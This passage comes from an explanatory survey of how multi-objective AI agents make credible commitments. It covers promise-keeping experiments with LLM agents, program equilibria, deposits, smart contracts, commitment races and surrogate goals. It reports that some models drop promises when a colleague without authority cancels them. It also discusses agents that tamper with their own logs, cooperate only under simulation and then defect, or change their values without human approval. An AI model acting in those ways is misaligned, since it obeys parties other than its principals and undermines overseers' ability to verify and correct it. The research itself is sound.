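| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 32% | 61% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 4% | 64% |
| gpt-6-luna | 36% | 21% | 58% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 17% | 0% | 28% |

Llama dropped promises just as often in the control condition, where nobody had cancelled them, so most of its failures were probably forgetting rather than obedience to unauthorised messages. Such messages did affect the larger Qwen model, raising its rate of dropped promises from about 31 to 64 per cent. When a colleague without authority directly cancelled a promise, this model dropped it in 89 per cent of cases and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83 per cent.

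A one-paragraph policy stating who may cancel a promise reduced unauthorised cancellations from 64 to 21 per cent for the larger Qwen model and from 28 to 1 per cent for gpt-6.1-sol. It had little effect on the two smallest Qwen and Gemma models in the table, which typically acknowledged a valid cancellation and then carried out the promise a few messages later, apparently because they did not track whether it was still in force.

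To test this, Wei and colleagues gave five of the models a ledger in which to record each promise and any change to it. With the ledger, Qwen3.5-9B carried out cancelled promises in 6 per cent of cases, down from 67 per cent. But without the policy, the ledger made unauthorised cancellations more common, because the models recorded them as valid and then acted on the record. With both the ledger and the policy, gpt-6-luna handled 83 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 49 per cent with the policy alone. A stored record, such as this ledger or the multipliers that Pitis's procrastinating agent depended on, protects a promise only if the agent updates it correctly.

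The conflict in this experiment is between people who give the agent instructions, not between objectives used to score its actions. The experiment is still relevant to agents with several principals, where a counterpart can look for the principal most willing to release the agent from a promise. It doesn't vary what the agent stands to gain, so it can't show how a tempting alternative would affect the same promise.

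### Games between programs that can read each other

Each of these agents has something its partners can't see, whether a private plan, a lost memory or a missing tool. Some researchers remove this uncertainty by having players submit programs that can read each other's code. Suppose each of the two delivery firms in the Prisoner's Dilemma submits a program that stays out of the crowded street if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise drives in. Both firms stay out and get 1. If one firm submits a different program, its rival drives in, and the firm that switched gets at most 0. Neither firm can gain by switching programs, even though they play only once.

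This arrangement fails if one program contains an extra space. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, describe a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots might seem to wait for each other forever, but a theorem by the logician Martin Löb resolves the circle:

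$$\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P$$

Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P were provable, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, so P would be true. The programs can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem P is provable, and both cooperate.

However, no general method can determine what every program will do. Language models may offer an approximate substitute, because they can read a program and judge how it is likely to behave. Lin and colleagues credit this idea to Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), which tested language models in games where every agent could see the others' code. That work relied mainly on prompting models to reason. Lin and colleagues instead have a model write a program in reply to its opponent's program, then improve it using the game's scores and tests of whether the code runs. They report that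 the method solved several standard coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together on a grid.

When a program's code is open, private plans can't explain a broken commitment, because the code determines what the program does. A partner can still misread the code. The method has so far succeeded mostly in games that reward players for coordinating, where they have less reason to betray each other than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player also has a single reward, so the results don't cover conflicting objectives within an agent. And the method applies only when a language model leaves the decision to a readable program. If the model makes the final choice, its partner must again judge a network that nobody can read.

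### An experiment that varies the number of objectives

None of these studies changes the number of objectives while measuring how often an agent keeps its promises. Researchers could do this with the trust game between the van and the shop. The design below is a proposal, not a published experiment. It uses the earlier weights of 0.5 for speed, 0.2 for cost and 0.3 for safety:

| Version | Scores for keeping the promise | Scores for breaking it | Weighted totals |
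|---|---|---|---|
| One objective | 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Three objectives that agree | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Three objectives that conflict | 2, 0, 0 | 7, 0, −5 | 1 and 2 |

An agent that followed the stated weights would have the same incentive to break its promise in all three versions. If it kept fewer promises in the second version than in the first, the cause would be the longer list of scores, not conflict. A difference between the second and third versions would suggest that conflict was the cause. Another set of trials should swap the scores for keeping and breaking the promise, to test whether conflict also makes agents break promises when keeping them would score higher. Neutral names for the actions would prevent words such as "speeding" from influencing the model.

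The other explanations also need controls. Repeating the promise just before the decision in half of the trials would reveal forgetting. Asking the agent to calculate the totals would reveal arithmetic errors, and listing the objectives in random order would average out the effect of position. Some trials should omit the promise to test whether it restrains the agent or the agent would have driven slowly anyway. The agent should also choose its own promise, and the researchers should record how much it offers, since agents can keep more promises by making weaker ones.

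The experiment would need about 300 independent trials per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in kept promises from 80 to 70 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Repeating one prompt 300 times would not be enough, because the result might depend on its wording. The researchers could then replace the single agent with three, one for each objective, and an arbiter that adds their scores. Comparing the two designs on the same payoffs would show whether dividing the work among subsystems itself has an effect.

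So far this measures only whether the agent is reliable. To measure credibility, a second participant would play the shop and decide whether to hand over the parcel. With the original payoffs, the shop should hand it over only if it expects the van to keep its promise more than half the time. Some shops would see the van's objectives and weights, some would see only its past conduct, and some would see both. If shops that saw three conflicting objectives refused vans that kept most of their promises, the extra objectives would have damaged the vans' credibility without making them less reliable.

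## Ways to make a multi-objective agent's promises binding

If shops refuse a van because they can't predict what its objectives will lead it to do, the operator can make the van's promises binding instead of asking the shops to trust it. Methods for doing this range from fines to mathematical proofs. Most of their inventors had single-objective agents in mind, so we usually have to infer how the methods would work for a multi-objective agent.

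### Agreements that the environment enforces

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian et al., 2025) defines a *Markov commitment game*, which adds two stages before every move. Each player first proposes an action for itself, then sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to them. If everyone commits, the environment carries out the proposed actions. If any player declines, the proposals are not binding and all players choose freely.

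The two delivery firms would both gain by keeping their vans out of a crowded street. If both propose to stay out and both commit, each gets 1. If either declines at the second stage, its rival is released too, so both drive in and get 0. Neither firm gains by backing out, and neither has to reveal its strategy for other situations. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* points out that legal contracts are conditional in the same way. But always declining is also an equilibrium, because neither firm can gain by changing its mind alone, so the firms still have to find the better one.

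Zhu and colleagues' learning method gives each agent three policies: one for proposing, one for committing and one for acting without an agreement. Each agent also estimates how changing its proposal would affect the others' willingness to commit. An optional constraint steers the agents towards proposals that benefit everyone:

$$E_{\mathbf{m}}[Q^i(s,\mathbf{m})]\;\ge\;E_{\mathbf{a}}[Q^i(s,\mathbf{a})]\qquad\text{for every player } i$$

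Here **m** is the list of proposed actions in situation s, and **a** is the list of actions the players would choose without an agreement. During training, the method penalises proposals that would leave any player worse off than they would be without an agreement.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time. Their probability of cooperating without an agreement fell to zero, so they cooperated only because the environment enforced the deal. Agents trained independently ended up defecting, as did agents that could offer each other payments. Zhu and colleagues attribute the latter result to the lack of contract rules tailored to the game. In a contribution game with 2, 3, 5 or 10 players, the constrained version of the method produced agreement more than 99 per cent of the time.

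One game needed agreements that covered more than one round. In each round, each player chooses to yield or insist. If only one yields, it loses 1 and the other gains 2. Otherwise, both get 0. No single-round deal benefits both players. Taking turns yielding earns each player 1 every two rounds, but a player who has just gained 2 would rather not yield next. When Zhu and colleagues let the agents commit to several rounds at once, the agents learned to take turns.

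Every player in these experiments has one reward. For a divided agent, a binding agreement over several steps would prevent the reversal that kept Pitis's procrastinator from working, because the agent could sign in the evening and have no choice in the morning. It would also reduce the harm that vetoes do to promises to act. In the earlier example, three subsystems with vetoes all consented about 51 per cent of the time. A five-day promise that needs fresh consent every day would survive only about 4 per cent of the time (0.512⁵), compared with 51 per cent if the subsystems consent only at the signing.

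The device can't repair failures that also keep the agent from accepting a binding deal. In the turn-taking game, the player who yields first values two rounds at −1 + 2γ. A planner with a discount factor of 0.4 would value them at −0.2 and refuse unless its partner yielded first. The agent that froze between two goals would also refuse, because it scores waiting at 1.8 and a binding deal to reach one goal at 1.

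### Contracts that carry payments

Outside a simulation, the environment rarely carries out promises by itself, but a contract can attach payments to them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study a leader who announces both what it will do and what it will pay for each outcome. If the leader takes action a₁ and wants the follower to take a₂, the smallest payment that suffices is

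$$P=\max_{a_2'}u_2(a_1,a_2')-u_2(a_1,a_2)$$

where u₂ is the follower's utility. The payment makes up the difference between the follower's best alternative and the action that the leader wants.

In the trust game, the van gains 1 by speeding, so the shop would have to pay it at least 1 for a slow delivery, which would use up the shop's entire gain. A deposit is cheaper because the van loses it only by breaking its promise, whereas the shop would have to pay a reward for every slow delivery.

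The shop also needs to know how the van weighs its objectives. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that a computer can efficiently find the leader's best commitment when there is one follower with known preferences. If the follower's preferences are private, as they are when the van's weights are undisclosed, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

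### A deposit that deters only one subsystem

The formula for the payment assumes that the follower has a single utility. Suppose the van has left a deposit with the shop, and that its speed and cost subsystems would both gain by breaking the promise. The numbers are invented:

| | Gain from breaking the promise | Loss for each euro forfeited |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3 | 0.1 |
| Cost | 4 | 1 |

A €10 deposit deters the cost subsystem, which would lose 10 to gain 4. It doesn't deter the speed subsystem, which values money only for the faster deliveries it can buy and so would lose 1 to gain 3.

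Whether the van keeps its promise now depends on the arbiter. If the arbiter adds the two values with equal weights of 1, breaking the promise gains 7 and loses 11, so the van keeps it. If the arbiter hands control to one subsystem at a time, the van breaks the promise whenever speed is in control. Let gᵢ be a subsystem's gain, vᵢ its loss per euro and wᵢ its weight. The deposit F then has to satisfy

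$$F>\frac{\sum_i w_i g_i}{\sum_i w_i v_i}\;\text{ if the arbiter adds,}\qquad F>\max_i\frac{g_i}{v_i}\;\text{ if any subsystem may take control}$$

The first limit is about €6.40 and the second is €30. Delaying the forfeit raises the second limit. If the speed subsystem has a discount factor of 0.5 and the van forfeits the deposit two steps after the breach, that limit is €120.

A deposit of any size would fail to deter a subsystem that placed no value on money. The operator can instead put up something that the subsystem values. If the speed subsystem loses 5 from a day's exclusion from the loading bay, then adding that penalty to the €10 deposit deters both subsystems. To design the penalty, the shop has to know how each subsystem values what it would lose.

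### Smart contracts and proofs

The van's operator might bribe whoever holds the deposit. A *smart contract* avoids this by using a program to hold the deposit and pay it out according to fixed rules. The program runs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls.

Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, describe two ways to assure users that a commitment device works as intended. One is to prove cryptographically that a computer has run the promised program correctly, and the other is to watch for violations and penalise them. Most systems in use in 2023 relied on penalties because proofs took a lot of computation. For a neural network the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, proofs made each run 10 to 20 times slower. Penalties fail when a violator can gain more from a single violation than it stands to lose.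 Sun and colleagues mention one such exploit that caused a loss of $20 million.

Even a smart contract that works perfectly depends on its inputs. Users may misreport them, and whoever decides the order of transactions can first read other people's transactions and then add a profitable one of their own. If a contract returns the van's deposit after a slow trip, it relies on the speed log, so the deposit won't restrain a speed subsystem that can edit that log.

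*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a device that checks an agent's actions in advance. The agent runs inside an enclosure called the Airlock. To use a tool, it must submit a proof that the contract will hold throughout the operation. If the proof is correct, the tool runs. Otherwise the tool doesn't run, and the agent receives an error message that helps it correct the request. The paper proves its guarantees for every possible agent, because they don't depend on any assumptions about the agent.

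The Airlock suits a divided agent well because it requires the same proof when a new subsystem takes control or the agent's weights change. It can therefore block a forbidden action whatever internal failure leads to it. Ensuring that a parcel is delivered is harder, because a van stuck between two customers requests no action for the Airlock to block. The van's contract eventually expires, and the customer receives a refund instead of a parcel. The proofs also rely on models of the tools, so a correct proof could be useless on the road if the model of the van's brakes is wrong.

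### Programs that run each other's code

A partner can also inspect the agent before deciding how to treat it. The two delivery firms' matching programs were an example of what Tennenholtz (2004) called a *program equilibrium*. A single extra space could break their arrangement, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle for this kind of reason in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. They study programs that run the opponent's code instead of comparing its text, so two opponents who act the same get the same treatment.

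*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a simple program of this type. It cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise does whatever the opponent does against it. When two copies meet, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and so on. At ε = 0.05, the chain lasts 20 levels on average before one copy cooperates unconditionally. Every level above copies that choice, so both programs cooperate.

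Suppose one of the delivery firms submits a program that always drives in. Its rival runs this program, sees the result and, 95 per cent of the time, drives in too. The first firm gets 2 in the remaining 5 per cent of cases and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.1, whereas it would have got 1 by cooperating.

A partner that runs a multi-objective agent's code can see what the arbiter finally chooses without working out how the subsystems' values combine. If the van would get stuck between two goals, the partner would see the simulated van wait. But the simulation has to start from the same stored information as the real van, including any changing weights, bidding budgets or record of past weather. The program also has to be unable to tell the simulation from the real situation, because otherwise it could cooperate in the simulation and defect afterwards.

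### Sharing information on conditions

An agent that opens its code to a partner may reveal more than it wants to. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, illustrate the problem with two countries that dispute a territory. The first offers a division without knowing how strong the second country's army is. Inspectors could find out, but they would also learn which of two places is the army's weak point. Without that information, the first country won't try to attack the weak point, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. The second country therefore refuses inspection even if it is strong. If it is strong but the first country thinks that unlikely, the offer is too low and they go to war.

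DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a device that discloses information only to players whose own devices will disclose theirs and carry out an agreed plan. They prove that such devices can support any efficient outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could expect if the others punished it. They also write a program that approximates the device, using Oesterheld's trick of occasionally cooperating unconditionally. A player who deviates from this program can gain at most

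$$\delta=\bar u\,\big((1-\varepsilon)^{-2}-1\big)$$

where ū is the largest payoff in the game. At ε = 0.01, the limit is about 2 per cent of that payoff.

Weights are private information too. A shop that inspected the van's code to check its safety weight might also learn the lowest price the van would accept. Conditional disclosure would let the van show its code only to shops whose programs were committed to ignoring that price.

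Sometimes a certificate is enough. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that deal with other organisations, suggests that an agent could certify that it has sufficient funds without revealing its balance. The van could do the same with its weights. With the scores used earlier for the trust game, a weighted sum favours driving slowly if

$$2w_{\text{speed}}>7w_{\text{speed}}-5w_{\text{safety}},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad w_{\text{safety}}>w_{\text{speed}}$$

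The shop therefore needs to know only that safety has a larger weight than speed.

### What a partner has to verify

That certificate assumes that the arbiter adds the subsystems' weighted values. Suppose the weights really are 0.3 for speed and 0.5 for safety, but the arbiter follows whichever subsystem submits the highest weighted value. The speed subsystem submits 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 for speeding and the safety subsystem submits 0 for driving slowly, so the van speeds. Even if the arbiter does add the values, the operator could restore the old weights after the shop has checked them.

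The shop therefore has to check the weights, the arbiter and who can change either of them before the delivery. Suppose it thinks each check has a 75 per cent chance of being sound, independently of the others, and that the van will speed if any is unsound. The van then keeps its promise with probability 0.75³, or about 42 per cent, which is below the one half the shop needs, so it refuses. At 90 per cent for each check, the probability rises to about 73 per cent and the shop should accept.

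DiGiovanni and Clifton say that a major practical obstacle is proving that the code an agent has shared is the code that governs its behaviour. They add that commitments may be implicit in a neural network's parameters, where another, independently trained agent might not be able to read them.

*Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, defines commitment ability as the ability to give others a model of one's future behaviour that matches the model one holds oneself. A divided agent can meet this definition and still mislead a client, as the sincere procrastinator did.

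Leskelä doubts that an agent made of separate parts is easier to inspect, even though each part is smaller than the whole. In a complex world, the parts of a capable agent are unlikely to be so separate that they can't be used together in underhanded ways. The agent may also have changed something in its surroundings before the inspection began.

The parties could jointly build a more powerful system to judge whether each of them is sincere. Leskelä thinks the system might have to infer sincerity from an agent's history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour, and that it could require more resources than the resulting cooperation is worth. Trust may also pass through intermediaries. An agent that shares many components with one party and has a long history with another can vouch for each to the other.

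The Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 research agenda mentions a different option, in which an AI deploys subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. For a single delivery, the van's operator could hand control to a small program whose only instruction is to drive to the shop's address at less than 30 kilometres an hour. The van's usual subsystems would not control the trip. The shop would still need to check that the operator can't replace the program on the way. As Leskelä notes, delegation helps only if the appointment is credible, and a delegate as complex as its principal is no easier to understand.

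The delegate also needs authority over whatever has to carry out the promise. Tang and colleagues count "A colleague will call you back" as an empty commitment when the agent has no way to delegate the call. A negotiating program that promises how the van's safety subsystem will behave also makes an empty commitment, unless the arbiter has to carry out what the program agrees to.

### When a promise should give way

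A device that works too well can force an agent to keep a promise that has become harmful. Suppose an irrevocable commitment to use a certain road is worth 1 to the van's operator on a normal day and −9 if the road floods, while having no commitment is worth 0. If f is the probability of a flood, the commitment is worthwhile when

$$(1-f)\cdot 1-9f>0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad f<0.1$$

The contract could make an exception for floods, but if the van decides whether there is a flood, it can claim one whenever it wants to take another road. Relying on a sensor that both sides trust would keep the promise credible, but the exceptions would cover only the dangers that the contract lists. Leskelä makes a similar point about nuclear deterrence, where unforeseen details such as unusual weather have led to near-launches. Simple automatic devices respond to very little, which makes them easy for others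 to understand but also inflexible.

Binding an agent also limits the people it serves, who may need to correct it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that a principal approve irreversible or high-value transactions before the agent commits to them, and that contracts include a cancellation period. Approval before signing doesn't weaken the promise afterwards, but a cancellation period does until it ends, so a cautious shop would wait before relying on the promise. Pitis's N-step commitment has the opposite timing, binding the agent at first and releasing it later.

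A payment can reconcile some of these aims. The contract could let the operator stop the van at any time, but make the operator forfeit €10 for doing so. An operator who discovered a dangerous fault would stop the van and pay, while one who had only a slightly better use for it would let it continue. This works when money can make up for a broken promise, but it does little for someone who relied on the van to deliver urgent medicine.

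### Commitment races

The same devices can make threats binding. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives an example. One player has a coin and can give it to the other, who can then trigger a nuclear catastrophe. The first player normally keeps the coin, because the second would not destroy the world after failing to get it. But if the second player can first deploy a program that triggers the catastrophe unless it receives the coin, the first player hands it over.

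Landis and Schwartzbach also compare two published mechanisms for holding a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. In one, the seller can deploy a program that forces the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item that arrived, which costs the buyer a deposit. The other resists such attacks. A deposit scheme that works between ordinary traders may therefore fail once one of them can make irrevocable commitments.

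Moving first is usually an advantage in these situations, and *The Commitment Races problem* argues that this could lead AI systems to commit too early. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before finding out that their demands are incompatible.

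*The Commitment Races problem* argues that even capable agents that foresee the crash might not wait, because each gains by committing before the others do, although all would gain if everyone thought for longer. They may therefore make their most important commitments while they still understand little about one another.

Conditional commitments look like a better answer, but the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that they invite exploitation. Each AI could demand 60 per cent unless it verified that the other had already made an incompatible demand. A rival that knew about this condition could then make a high demand and expect the first AI to back down. Each may therefore prefer an unconditional demand.

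Others propose that agents refuse to reward threats at all, since nobody gains by threatening an agent that never gives in. But it is hard to agree on what counts as a threat. *The Commitment Races problem* gives a hypothetical example of two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies. One counts any demand above Nash's bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses a different formula for a fair division. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully and they go to war.

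Leskelä argues that promises of mutual benefit should be easier to make credible than extortion. Many ways of proving a commitment need the other side's cooperation, and a target has little reason to help someone prove a threat against it. Simple automatic devices can still make a threat credible, because the target can understand them without cooperating.

An agent whose subsystems must all approve a commitment will probably be slower to commit than a rival with one objective, and may have to accept the rival's terms. But the delay could also give it more chance to notice that the rival has already committed. No source tests whether internal division has these effects.

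### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach is to reduce the harm done when bargaining fails. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the way agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. Agents can adopt one without agreeing on what is fair.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 per cent share for its own values, while the other demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Under a *renegotiation* program, both keep these demands, but if they fail to agree, each proposes a contest for control without doomsday devices. Because the proposals match, they carry out that contest instead of the more destructive conflict.

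Some safe Pareto improvements need only promises that others can check afterwards. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study disarmament, in which players promise not to use certain actions, and anyone who watches the game can detect a breach. They also study *token games*, in which players promise to let the result of a token game decide what they do in the real game, then announce token moves that have no effect of their own. Checking a multi-objective agent's conduct afterwards avoids the need to inspect its weights, but something must still make every subsystem that may take control keep the promise.

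Agents may still refuse to take part. They may prefer different improvements and have to bargain over them, or they may fear that making conflict less harmful will encourage higher demands. An agent can address this fear by making the same demands as it would if the other side hadn't joined. The Center on Long-Term Risk is still investigating whether that is enough. For example, an agent that expects most others to join might demand 60 per cent from everyone, when it would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had expected them to refuse.

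A *surrogate goal* gives an agent something harmless to protect, so that threats target it instead of what the operator values. Suppose an extortionist threatens to destroy the van's parcels unless the operator pays 10. Carrying out the threat costs the extortionist 2, and the van gives in 60 per cent of the time, so the extortionist expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2. The operator then makes the van care as much about a meaningless number on a public screen as about the parcels. Erasing the number costs the extortionist 1. If the van gives in to this threat equally often, the extortionist expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6 and threatens the number instead. The van pays no more often than before, and when it refuses, the extortionist erases the number and leaves the parcels intact.

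In a divided agent, the surrogate goal has to influence whichever part decides whether to pay. Suppose a subsystem that ignores the number is in control half the time, so the van gives in to the new threat only 30 per cent of the time. The extortionist then expects 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3 from that threat and goes back to threatening the parcels.

Surrogate goals can also conflict with human control. A developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when it couldn't reach anyone. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception for that case and thinks it would add very little risk of misalignment. As with the exception for floods, someone other than the AI would need to confirm that the condition had been met.
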